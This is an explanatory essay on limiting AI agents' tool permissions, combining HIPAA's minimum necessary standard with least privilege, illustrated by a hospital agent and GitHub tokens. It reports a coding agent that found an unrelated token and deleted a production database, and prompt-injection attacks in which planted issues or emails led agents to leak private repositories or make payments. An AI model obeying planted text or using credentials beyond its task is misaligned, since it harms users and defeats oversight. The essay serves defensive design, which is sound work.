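# The minimum necessary principle as a design rule for AI agents' tool permissions

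## AI agents, their tools and their permissions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and calling software tools, which are operations such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. A person states the task in ordinary language, and the model works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The request sets off searches, retrievals and a write to disk, none of which the user spelled out.

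An agent has no fixed purpose, unlike a phone app, whose developer knows which permissions to request when the user installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user asking an agent to comment on a single issue in GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and track their work. The agent needs access only to that issue's page and comment box, but nobody can know this until the request arrives.

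HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals and others who hold medical records to use, disclose and request only the minimum necessary for a purpose, a rule that long predates AI agents. Security engineers use the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the permissions its job requires. Both principles are relevant to a hospital that uses an agent to work on its records.

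### A hospital agent with two tasks

Suppose a hospital runs an agent with five tools, which let it search for patients, read charts, read insurance coverage, write to charts and send messages to insurers. A clerk asks it to request an insurer's approval for one patient's MRI scan. The agent has to find the patient, check the coverage, take from the chart whatever shows that the scan is warranted, and send that to the insurer. HIPAA classes the purpose of this task as payment. Later, the patient's treating doctor asks the agent for a summary of the chart, and the purpose is treatment.

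The MRI request requires part of the chart and a way to send it outside the hospital. The summary may require nearly the whole chart but no way to send anything. If the agent keeps all five tools, for all patients, during both tasks, it can also change a medication list, open another patient's chart, or message an insurer not involved in the case. Should a rule written for people who handle records govern what this agent is allowed to access?

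### One tool call, step by step

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. A tool server publishes a list of operations, and the application calls them by name in a fixed message format (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*). The protocol's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

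Before the clerk asks for anything, the application fetches the list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it expects, and gives the list to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, allows a server to limit this list to the tools that the caller's credentials cover. For the chart summary, the hospital could drop insurer messaging from the list. This takes little effort but is rather coarse, because the chart-reading tool stays on the list and can still open any chart in the hospital.

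The clerk's request comes next, and it gives a goal but no operations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for turning such a request into explicit limits on the task's operations, objects, recipients and time window. For the MRI, the agent might be limited to one patient and one insurer, with no permission to write to the chart, and its access might end once the request has gone to the insurer.

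The model now produces a call: the name of the chart-reading tool, the patient's number and perhaps the part of the chart to read. The call is structured text and has no effect unless the application around the model carries it out. The application can first compare the call with the envelope, refuse it, or show it to the clerk. The protocol's maintainers recommend that a person always have the chance to deny a call. Developers also train models to make fewer improper calls, but Christodorescu and colleagues note that a check that works 99% of the time leaves an attacker the remaining 1%. Surapani and colleagues would therefore treat the model's output as only one input to the authorization decision.

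If the application passes the call on, the tool server turns it into a query to the hospital's record system. The server receives the exact arguments and can reject a patient number that does not belong to the task, provided someone has supplied the correct number. The computer running the server can impose a coarser limit on which files and networks the server's process may access. This limit will stop a stray command from wiping a disk, but it will not distinguish a proper message to an insurer from an improper one.

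The server gets an answer by presenting a credential, which is a token, key or password that lets its holder exercise permissions. If the token is read-only, the record system will refuse to change the chart, whatever the model proposed. The record system also applies its own rules about who may open which record. This is the firmest check, but it is often based on the least information, because the record system may receive only a valid credential and nothing about the MRI or the clerk who asked for it.

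The server then returns its answer to the model's context, the text the model works from, where it can influence every later call. Before sending the answer, the server can remove fields that the task does not need. If it does not, revoking access later does little good, because the information remains available after the permission to read it has ended. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) includes this persistence of information in its model of permissions.

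Surapani and colleagues compare six places for a check and find that checks closer to the resource are better at enforcement but have less information about the task than checks closer to the model. They recommend combining checks at several of these places. The trade-off complicates any rule based on purpose, such as HIPAA's, because the application the clerk uses has the best evidence of the purpose, while the record system, which is best able to block a request, may have none.

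### Permissions, credentials and authority

A permission is an allowed operation on a particular resource. For example, permission to read a patient's chart is separate from permission to write to it. A credential's scope is a label for the operations and resources the credential covers.

Online services commonly manage credentials and scopes through OAuth, a standard that lets an application access someone's data without that person's password. If the owner approves, an authorization server issues the application an access token, a credential with a scope and a lifetime. The service that hosts the data checks the token when the application presents it. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard, describes an application that requests a read-only scope because it doesn't need to update anything.

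OAuth lets each service define its own scopes, and ordinary scopes are broad. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope for reading files doesn't specify the purpose of the task, which documents matter to it or when it ends. For example, a hospital cannot use a scope for reading charts to restrict an agent to one patient's imaging orders and end its access when the insurer replies.

The Model Context Protocol has the same difficulty because it uses OAuth for access to remote tool servers. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) states that an application should request only the scopes it needs, starting with those the server names when it rejects a first request. If the server names none, the application requests every scope in the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but this depends on the server's developer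 keeping it short. Authorization is optional in the protocol.

An agent's authority is broader than its permissions because it includes everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through the tools and credentials within its reach. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site for storing code. Its user signs in with an older type of token that covers every repository (a project's store of code) the user can access, then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools on that repository, but the token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, on all the user's repositories.

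An agent's authority also grows when it can combine tools. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to access a document need not include permission to transmit it, and that each boundary the data crosses needs a separate decision. Unless something stops it, a hospital agent with both a chart-reading tool and a messaging tool can send any chart it can open to any insurer it can message, even though nobody at the hospital decided to allow that.

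### Whose authority the agent carries

An agent can get its authority in two ways. A user can delegate some of their own authority, as when the clerk signs in and approves the agent's access. The agent then acts for the clerk, ideally with fewer permissions than the clerk has. The hospital can also issue credentials to the agent itself, much as it would to server software. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses the term "non-human identity" for an agent that holds credentials and permissions but has no independent intent. OAuth also supports this second method, with a procedure for applications that act on their own behalf under an arrangement made in advance.

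It is careless to delegate by letting the agent reuse the user's token. *AI Identity* (2026) classes this as impersonation, and it ruins accountability because the record system logs every chart the agent opened under the clerk's name. A token that names the user and the agent in separate fields lets the hospital tell afterwards which of them acted.

Both routes tend to give an agent too much access. Doctors may have wide access to charts because they cover for colleagues and treat emergencies, and an agent that borrows all of a doctor's access gets the same range even when it only has to write one summary. An agent with its own identity typically gets a single set of permissions to cover every task anyone may send it. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a set large enough for all of an agent's tasks will often exceed what any particular task requires. The hospital agent, for example,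 would have its messaging tool even while it summarised charts.

Agents also hand parts of a task to other agents, which can spread excess permissions. Authority should narrow at each hand-over, so that an agent that only checks coverage cannot read charts. According to *Bounded Agents*, the established OAuth mechanisms can record this chain of delegation, but they do not compute and enforce the narrowing.

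### How excess access does harm

The simplest way for an agent to do harm is by making a mistake. For example, a patient search might return two people with the same name, and the agent might attach the wrong person's chart to an MRI request. If the agent had been able to open only the right patient's chart, the attempt would have failed with an error message.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "overeager behaviour" for cases where an agent understands the user's goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. A similar case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software runs rental businesses. Alger (2026) reports in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* that a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing,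 when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public register of AI incidents, reports a 30-hour outage and attributes the deletion to a misreading of the task. That would make it a mistake rather than overzealousness. The distinction hardly matters for the design of permissions, because in either case an agent doing test work had access to a token that could delete live data. The company's founder said that the agent afterwards listed the rules it had violated, so written rules evidently did not stop it.

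In a prompt injection attack, an adversary plants instructions in content an agent reads to divert it from its user's task. Surapani and colleagues trace how this can happen to an agent asked to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains instructions to make a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service at the end of the chain can confirm who called it, but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

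The GitHub token described earlier made the same kind of attack possible. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could read only the repository in question would have prevented this.

Agents can't ignore every instruction that does not come from their user, because much useful work depends on following instructions found along the way. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which an agent must read and follow to use the tools at all. In their view, an injection differs from a sensible change of plan in where the instruction came from and how far it shifts the task. The hospital agent will face hard cases of this sort. Suppose the insurer replies that it cannot approve the MRI without the notes from the patient's last orthopaedic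 visit. The agent should probably send them. If the insurer asks for the patient's entire chart, the agent probably should not send it, even though the sender, the channel and the scan are the same in both cases.

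## What the minimum necessary standard requires

Insurers asked hospitals for patients' whole charts long before hospitals used AI agents, and HIPAA regulates such requests through its minimum necessary standard. The standard is part of the Privacy Rule, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first issued in December 2000. Section 164.502(b) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the duty and its exceptions, and section 164.514(d) sets out the steps an organisation must take to comply.

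### The duty and who owes it

Under the HIPAA privacy rule, an organisation must "make reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" for its intended purpose. The law firm Bricker Graydon reprints the rule with HHS's commentary in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. Protected health information is identifiable health information that HIPAA covers, whether spoken, written or stored on a computer.

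The duty applies to uses, disclosures and requests. A use happens inside the organisation, as when the hospital's clerk reads a chart. A disclosure releases information to someone outside, such as an insurer. A request is for information held by another organisation, so the insurer has its own duty when it asks the hospital for notes.

The standard binds what HIPAA calls "covered entities", which are health plans, most healthcare providers, and the clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats. It also binds their business associates, which are outside firms that handle protected health information on their behalf. A company that runs the hospital's agent on its own servers would normally be a business associate. Since HHS amended the rule in 2013, a business associate that violates the standard is itself liable for an unlawful use or disclosure. Its contract must also require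 it to stay within the hospital's minimum necessary policies.

HHS's original proposal was stricter than the rule it adopted. According to HHS's account, which Bricker Graydon reprints, organisations would have had to make "all reasonable efforts" and, as far as their technology allowed, decide separately for each use or disclosure how much information was necessary. HHS listed factors for them to weigh, including the amount of information, the number of extra people who would see it, the chance that it would be passed on, the cost of limiting it, and whether data without names would serve almost as well.

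Doctors and hospitals objected strongly, arguing that nobody can know in advance exactly what another caregiver will need and that edited records would leave out something crucial. HHS conceded much of this. It deleted the word "all" and replaced the review of each use with general policies based on people's roles. In 2002 it also removed the phrase "reasonably ensure" from the rule because some readers thought it implied an absolute standard. HHS says the standard should be consistent with professional judgment and not override it.

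HHS originally proposed a fresh decision for every task, but dropped the idea for uses because people could not work that way.

### Access inside the organisation

Section 164.514(d)(2) governs how a covered entity uses protected health information. The entity must first identify the persons, or classes of persons, in its workforce who need this information to do their jobs. For each person or class, it must then identify the categories of information they need and any conditions on their access. Finally, it must make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly.

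HHS gives the example of a hospital that lets on-duty nurses see all the information about patients in their ward. The class of staff is nurses, the category of information is the whole record, and the conditions are the ward and the shift. In another example, an insurer could give the underwriting analysts who set premiums free access to aggregate claims data but require a manager's documented approval before they open an identifiable member's claims.

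The nursing policy is rather loose. A nurse on duty can open the chart of any patient in the ward, including a colleague's patients, and the hospital will still have complied. HHS deliberately set no requirements specific to a particular use of information, and its later guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, confirms that a hospital need not review each use individually.

The analysts' policy shows that the same provision can support much tighter restrictions. An organisation may attach a condition such as prior approval to its most sensitive categories and leave the rest open. The rule requires the organisation to consider conditions but largely lets it choose them.

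### Disclosures, requests and reliance

The standard is stricter about information that leaves the organisation. A covered entity must have policies, which may be standard protocols, that limit its routine and recurring disclosures to the amount reasonably necessary. According to HHS, the protocol identifies the types of information, the types of recipient and the conditions that apply. For example, a hospital that sends dictated notes to a transcription service could specify once which part of the record the service receives, without having to review each batch.

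HHS accepts that disclosures of the same type will vary and asks only that the protocol address the typical case. Following a protocol for MRI requests will therefore sometimes mean sending a little more than a particular insurer needs.

For every other disclosure, the covered entity must develop criteria for limiting the information and review each request against them. Similarly, when it requests information from another covered entity, it can follow a protocol for routine requests but must review unusual ones individually.

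The holder of a record often doesn't know what the recipient needs. The rule deals with this by letting the holder rely on certain requesters, if that is reasonable in the circumstances, to have asked for no more than the minimum. They are:

- a public official who states that the information is the minimum necessary for a purpose the rule permits;
- another covered entity;
- a professional in the organisation's own workforce, or working for it as a business associate, who needs the information to provide professional services and states that it is the minimum necessary;
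- a researcher with suitable documentation, such as that of an ethics board.

The holder of the information may rely on the requester's judgment of what is necessary, but it can always make its own determination. HHS gave this discretion as a reason for refusing to exempt all disclosures between covered entities.

This seems a sensible division of labour, because an insurer knows better than a hospital what its reviewers look at. But it also lets a hospital comply without checking for itself how much information was needed. If the insurer habitually asks for slightly too much and each request looks reasonable, the hospital will disclose the excess. The main protection is then the insurer's own duty to limit its requests.

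### Whole records

Where the standard applies, section 164.514(d)(5) bars a covered entity from using, disclosing or requesting an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary. HHS presumes a violation if the entity discloses or requests the whole record without documenting that justification.

HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a short set of answers on the department's website, explains that a covered entity needs no case-by-case justification for the entire record if its policies document which purposes require it. HHS gives accreditation as an example, since a body that inspects a hospital's record-keeping may have to see complete records.

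In 2002, one commenter asked HHS to presume that whole records are justified for disease management, in which insurers help members manage chronic conditions. HHS refused. It agreed that such programmes may sometimes need the whole record, but not that they always do, and it kept the requirement for a documented reason.

### The six exceptions

The standard does not apply to:

1. disclosures to, or requests by, a healthcare provider for treatment;
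2. uses or disclosures made to the individual whom the information concerns;
3. uses or disclosures under the individual's written authorization;
4. disclosures to HHS when it enforces the rule;
5. uses or disclosures that other law requires;
6. uses or disclosures required for compliance with HIPAA's other administrative rules, such as those for standard electronic transactions.

The treatment exception, the most important of these, covers only disclosures to providers and requests by them. A surgeon at another hospital can ask for a patient's full history, and the hospital that holds it can send all of it. The exception does not cover uses, so staff who read records inside their own hospital to treat patients remain subject to the role-based policy.

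HHS made this distinction deliberately. It exempted the exchange of information between providers after commenters compared the original proposal to a gag clause and warned of medical errors. When some commenters later asked it to exempt all internal uses for treatment as well, it declined. In practice the difference can be small, because HHS expects hospitals to adopt policies that give treating staff the entire record as needed. But the hospital has to write and justify such a policy and decide which staff it covers, so a billing clerk does not get the whole record merely because the hospital's doctors do.

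HHS reached a similar compromise on mental health records. Some commenters wanted the standard to protect these records even in treatment, arguing that other providers don't need to know a patient's mental state. HHS kept the standard for internal uses of the records but exempted disclosures for treatment, because a patient's mental health can affect how other conditions should be treated.

The standard doesn't apply to disclosures a patient has authorized, but the authorization must describe the information in a specific and meaningful way, and the patient can refuse to sign it or negotiate a narrower one. The patient's decision then sets the limit, instead of the hospital's judgment about what is necessary.

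### The rule applied to the hospital agent

The MRI request involves a use, when someone reads the chart to find evidence for the scan, and a disclosure, when that evidence goes to the insurer. Both are for payment, so the treatment exception does not apply, even though the scan itself is part of the patient's treatment.

For the use, the hospital needs a policy on staff who seek insurers' approval. The policy might let them see coverage details, imaging orders and the ordering department's notes, but only for patients with a pending request. The rule does not require this much precision. A policy that let these staff open the relevant categories for any patient in the hospital could also be lawful, if the hospital had reasonable grounds for it.

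Hospitals routinely seek approval for scans, so a standard protocol can list what goes to the insurer: perhaps the order, the diagnosis, earlier imaging and the notes on treatments already tried. If the hospital submits the request as a HIPAA standard transaction, the exception for administrative rules exempts the data fields that the transaction format requires from the minimum necessary standard. HHS states that the standard still applies to optional information, so it covers any extra chart notes the clerk attaches.

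Suppose the insurer replies by asking for more information. If it asks for the notes of the last orthopaedic visit, the hospital may reasonably rely on the request, since the insurer is a covered entity and the notes are plainly relevant to the scan. If it asks for the entire chart, relying on the request looks much less reasonable. The hospital would need a documented justification for sending the whole record, and if its protocol does not cover such requests, someone should review this one individually. The Privacy Rule thus supports treating the two replies differently, as common sense suggests, although the distinction depends largely on what counts as "reasonable".

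The chart summary is an internal use for treatment, so the role-based policy governs it. The policy may let the treating doctor use the whole record, but it must do so explicitly and include a justification. Under such a policy, a summary drawn from the entire chart would comply. If the doctor later sends the summary to a specialist treating the patient at another hospital, the treatment exception covers that disclosure.

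The standard limits information, not the other things a tool can do, so it doesn't determine whether the agent in either task should be able to change a medication list. Whether the standard suits agents is a separate question from whether a hospital can apply it to the work agents do.

### The final rule of November 2026

HHS published a final rule amending the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848). The changes take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (B-338944), a report the Government Accountability Office sent to Congress on 3 December, which also gives the publication date. Covered entities have until 19 July 2027 to comply (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*).

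The amendments began with HHS's *Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2021), which included a seventh exception to the minimum necessary standard. According to the insurance broker EPIC Brokers, the exception would cover disclosures to, or requests by, a health plan or provider for care coordination or case management for individual patients. The activity would have to count as treatment or as "health care operations", HIPAA's term for running a healthcare organisation. NCVHS (2026), a committee that advises HHS on health data, noted that programmes aimed at whole populations would stay under the standard.

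Gayed reports that the final rule adds a related section, 164.506(c)(6), which lets covered entities disclose health information without the patient's authorization to social services agencies, community organisations and similar bodies that help coordinate an individual's care. For example, an insurer's care manager could talk to a housing agency about a diabetic patient who keeps missing appointments.

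This does not mean that HHS adopted the proposed exception. A permission to disclose lets the care manager talk to the agency, but only an exception to the minimum necessary standard would let the manager share more than the agency needs. The proposed exception would not have covered a housing agency, because a housing agency is neither a health plan nor a provider. A hospital that intends to use agents for care coordination should check whether section 164.502(b)(2), as amended, lists six exceptions or seven.

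The answer does not affect the hospital agent's two tasks, because the MRI request is for payment, which the proposal did not cover, and the chart summary never leaves the hospital.

Another part of the final rule affects agents that work for patients. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that people now have the right to receive their own records through a personal health app, if the organisation can produce them in that form. The rule distinguishes apps that serve the individual from products that act for a healthcare organisation. Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) adds that the definition of a personal health app excludes apps managed by covered entities or their business associates.

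If a patient has their records sent to their own AI assistant, the disclosure would probably fall under the exception for disclosures to the individual, so the hospital would not have to trim the records. The standard would apply if the hospital used the same model to read the same chart.

### Data minimisation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a wider principle, data minimisation. Article 5(1)(c) requires that personal data be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. Processing includes collection and storage, so a European hospital must be able to justify asking a patient for information and keeping the answer. HIPAA's standard does not restrict what a hospital asks its own patients. The GDPR principle also has no general exception for treatment, although the word "adequate" should prevent anyone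 from using it to justify a record too thin for safe treatment. Article 25(2) requires organisations to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how accessible the data are as well as how much they collect. The Privacy Rule is narrower but gives more detailed instructions about roles, protocols and the review of requests.

### Access limits in daily hospital work

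Role-based limits can be hard to work with, although HHS wrote in 2002 that it was not aware of any workability issues with the minimum necessary standard. Patients move between wards, staff cover for one another, and a specialist may need a chart at short notice. Any policy strict enough to keep out staff who are merely curious will sometimes block a doctor who has a good reason to see the record.

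Many hospitals therefore let staff override a refusal, which is known as "breaking the glass" after the glass cover on a fire alarm. The user typically gives a reason, and the system opens the record and logs the access so that someone can check it afterwards. The arrangement depends on overrides being rare enough for someone to review them.

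## Least privilege in computer security

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for protecting data on shared computers, including least privilege. It also defined a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether they need it. A doctor who has to give a reason before getting break-the-glass access to a patient's records is following a prescript.

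### The principle and the reasons for it

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage an accident or error can do. This also leaves fewer ways for privileged programs to interact, which makes improper use of privileges less likely and means fewer programs to audit when someone investigates a misuse.

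Least privilege protects against bugs as well as attacks, since a program that cannot write to a file cannot corrupt it. The principle suits AI agents well because nobody can list their possible mistakes in advance.

In one example from the paper, an airline's booking clerks can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names they supply. Boarding clerks use the same records but can also print the full passenger list for their own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the booking clerks so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

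Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings, not as absolute rules. In their view, a design that violates one deserves a careful review, which may find that the violation is unimportant.

### Excess and shortfall

The principle is easier to measure when stated with sets. Parkinson and colleagues write each permission as a pair of an operation and a resource. Let G be the set of pairs an agent holds, and N the set its task needs.

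- G − N, the pairs in G that are not in N, is the excess: what the agent can do but has no need to do.
- N − G, the pairs in N that are not in G, is the shortfall: what the task needs but the agent cannot do.

An agent has the least privilege for its task when G equals N. Finding N is itself hard.

An agent can have an excess and a shortfall of permissions at the same time, because even a very large G may not contain all of N. This happens easily when someone chooses G before the task exists, and it can also happen when the task changes partway through a conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue and then to summarise it. The system could clear the agent's context and work out the permissions afresh, which is secure but erases what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, text from an attacker may influence the new permissions.

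People notice a missing permission quickly because a call fails and the task stops, but an unneeded one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder used a similar asymmetry to argue that a system should start from no access and add permissions. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon reports, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions wrongly allows access and may go unnoticed.

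### The GitHub token in numbers

An agent's permissions can far exceed what its task requires. The GitHub token described earlier comes with roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can write. According to GitHub's published tool list (2026), the writing tools can delete files, merge changes into a project and create new repositories. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs only the tool that lists issues and the tool that reads them.

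Suppose the user can reach 50 repositories, as in an example that Parkinson and colleagues work through. If each tool is an operation and each repository a resource, G holds about 40 × 50 = 2,000 pairs, of which about 800 can write. N holds two. Narrower setups reduce the excess by very different amounts:

| Setup | Pairs in G | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Broad token, default tools, 50 repositories | 2,000 | 1,998 |
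| Broad token, read-only tools, 50 repositories | 1,200 | 1,198 |
| Token for one repository, default tools | 40 | 38 |
| Token for one repository, read-only tools | 24 | 22 |
| Token for one repository, the two tools needed | 2 | 0 |

These figures are approximate because a few tools, such as user search, do not act on a repository. A token for one repository removes about 98% of the pairs, while read-only mode removes about 40%. A user with time for only one change would do better to narrow the token, unless their main worry is that the agent will delete something.

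Now suppose the user asks the same agent to fix a failing build. GitHub's default tools do not include those for its build service, so the agent has no tool for reading the log that would show why the build failed, although it can delete files in 49 repositories unrelated to the build.

### An attack that used the excess

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which an agent published its user's private data. Researchers at the company, which sells security software for agents, set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. They planted a malicious issue in the public repository, where anyone can file one. When the user asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted issue, went through the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change)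 in the public repository. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

The task required the agent to read the issues, so least privilege would not have kept the malicious instruction out. The harm came from two permissions the task did not need, one to read private repositories and one to open a pull request. This attack would have failed if the agent had lacked either one.

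By default, the application the researchers used asks its user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow calls and then stop watching. The company found no flaw in GitHub's server code and argued that GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch, because every tool had worked as intended.

### Five levels at which to limit an agent

Developers can limit an agent's privileges by restricting the tools it sees, the calls it makes, the arguments in those calls, the data they return, and the tasks it delegates to other agents. GitHub's server offers or illustrates all five kinds of restriction.

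The simplest limit is on the tools the agent sees. In January, GitHub (2026) began to hide tools that fall outside the scopes of a classic token, the older type in the example above. Users can also choose individual tools or switch to read-only mode. Hiding tools is a coarse limit, because one tool may cover several operations. GitHub has merged many of its tools into fewer, broader ones, which for project management halved the space the tool list took up in the model's context. A user can no longer hide label deletion without also hiding label creation, for instance, because one tool does both. Hiding a tool does not reduce the token's permissions either. If the agent has a command line and can read the file holding the token, it can contact GitHub directly, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

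Checking each call closes part of this gap. With GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens, the server shows the agent every tool, but GitHub refuses any call the token does not cover. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object. They were wary of designs that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because someone's authority may have changed since. Surapani and colleagues would extend the check for agents to the origin of whatever prompted the call. A request to open a pull request might then succeed if it came from the user but fail if it came from an issue filed by a stranger.

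Limits on arguments control which resource a tool acts on. Most of GitHub's tools take the repository's name as an argument, and Invariant Labs proposes a rule that blocks a call if it names a different repository from an earlier call in the same session. The rule would have stopped the demonstration attack at the first private repository. It would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as updating a program and the library it uses. Some tools have no repository argument for the rule to compare. GitHub's code search, for example, takes a free-text query in which the repository is an optional search term.

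The server can also limit the data it returns. In December, GitHub (2025) described a lockdown mode for public repositories, which shows the agent only content from people who have the right to change the code. The mode is meant to block issues like the one Invariant Labs planted. But strangers report many of the bugs in a public project, so the mode also withholds data that some tasks need, and a summary of open issues could miss much of what the user wanted to know. Four months earlier, GitHub (2025) had announced that its server would scan the data passing to and from public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This protection has few drawbacks, but it would not have caught a salary, because it looks only for credentials.

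Delegation is harder to limit, because the agent that receives the task has permissions of its own. An optional tool on GitHub's server assigns an issue to GitHub's own coding agent, with free-text instructions. A reviewer who looked only at the first agent's tools would underestimate that agent's authority. Parkinson and colleagues propose a design in which a sub-agent inherits its parent's restrictions, so an agent cannot escape a limit by starting a sub-agent.

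### Dangerous combinations

A count of excess permissions can be badly misleading because it gives every pair the same weight. An agent with read-only tools for all 50 repositories has about 1,200 pairs. Another agent might have only three, which let it read the issues of a public repository, read the code of one private repository, and open pull requests in the public one. Those three are enough to leak the private code, while the first agent can read far more but has no GitHub tool for publishing what it reads.

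Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The combination is dangerous because models follow instructions in whatever they read and cannot reliably tell who wrote those instructions. Blocking external communication is hard because an agent can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's server or by giving the user a link to click. Willison observes that companies usually fix these leaks in their own products by blocking the route the data takes out. They can't do this for users who combine tools from several sources, because any of those tools may supply the missing condition.

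Least privilege helps when an agent's excess permissions supply one of the trifecta's three ingredients, but some tasks need all three. Parkinson and colleagues mention a programmer who wants to move private code into a public repository, which is legitimate work. If the job also involves reading issues written by strangers, an agent with no excess permissions still has all three ingredients. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 real attacks on agents and judged that fewer than half violated least privilege, while most violated secure information flow, the rules on where data may go.

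Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without a fresh session, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. In Meta's example, an attacker tries to turn an email assistant against its user with a spam message. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no private data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

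The hospital's MRI task has all three properties, because the agent reads the insurer's replies, opens a chart and sends messages out. Under Meta's third option, the hospital could let the agent message only the insurer that covers the patient. An attacker who planted text in a reply could then no longer get the agent to send the chart to a stranger, but could still get it to send the insurer the whole chart. In that case, the hospital would probably have violated the minimum necessary standard while satisfying the Rule of Two.

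The rule does not deal with ordinary mistakes either. The accounts of the PocketOS deletion mention no planted instruction, so keeping untrusted text away from that agent would have satisfied the rule without preventing the deletion. Meta acknowledges this limit and says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

Combinations can also build up over time. An agent might read a private file, lose permission to read it, and later gain permission to publish what is still in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore have the session record everything it has had access to. In their simulation of an attack like the one on GitHub, the system refuses to let the agent open a pull request even after the agent's access to private code has ended, and only discarding the agent's context clears the record. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described this sort of control as "putting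 strings on information", for example by letting a tax adviser see a client's income but not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They knew of few systems that did this, and none that did it completely.

### Permissions spread across several agents

Suppose the hospital divides the MRI work among three agents. The first reads insurers' messages and adds tasks to a shared queue. The second takes tasks from the queue and copies extracts from charts into a folder, and the third sends the folder's contents to insurers. A reviewer who treats the queue and the folder as trusted internal sources will find that each agent satisfies the Rule of Two. Yet an instruction planted in an insurer's message can reach the second agent through the queue, and the third can then send the extracts out.

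In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to find these chains before an organisation deploys its agents. The method draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read. It also draws links in both directions between any two agents that can message each other, since a reply can carry instructions too.

The method decides which links between agents to keep by scoring how far apart in the organisation the two agents' actions reach. The base score for a pair of actions is 2^−(2D + 1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both of the resources they touch. If the two resources share only the hospital as a whole, D is 0 and the score is 1/2. If they belong to the same department, D is 1 and the score is 1/8. A multiplier between 1 and 2 then raises the score for sensitive resources. The method keeps a link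 if the highest score between the two agents reaches a threshold that the organisation sets, and it treats each agent as able to perform the actions of every agent it can reach through these links.

Parisel also considers agents that cannot open a record themselves but can approve someone else's access to it. Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem in 1975. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file, they wrote, one has to check whether he can change the list of people who may read it, then whether he can change who may edit that list, and so on. According to Parisel, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman later showed that such questions are generally hard to decide unless the designer restricts the system.

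Parisel's method is deliberately cautious because it links agents when one might influence another, even if no data has moved between them. In a hospital where most agents can message one another, a low threshold would connect nearly all of them and give a reviewer little help, while a high one might miss the queue. Parisel illustrates the method on a representative organisation, but this doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms in a real one. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, identify limits on combined permissions as one of the two main remaining gaps.

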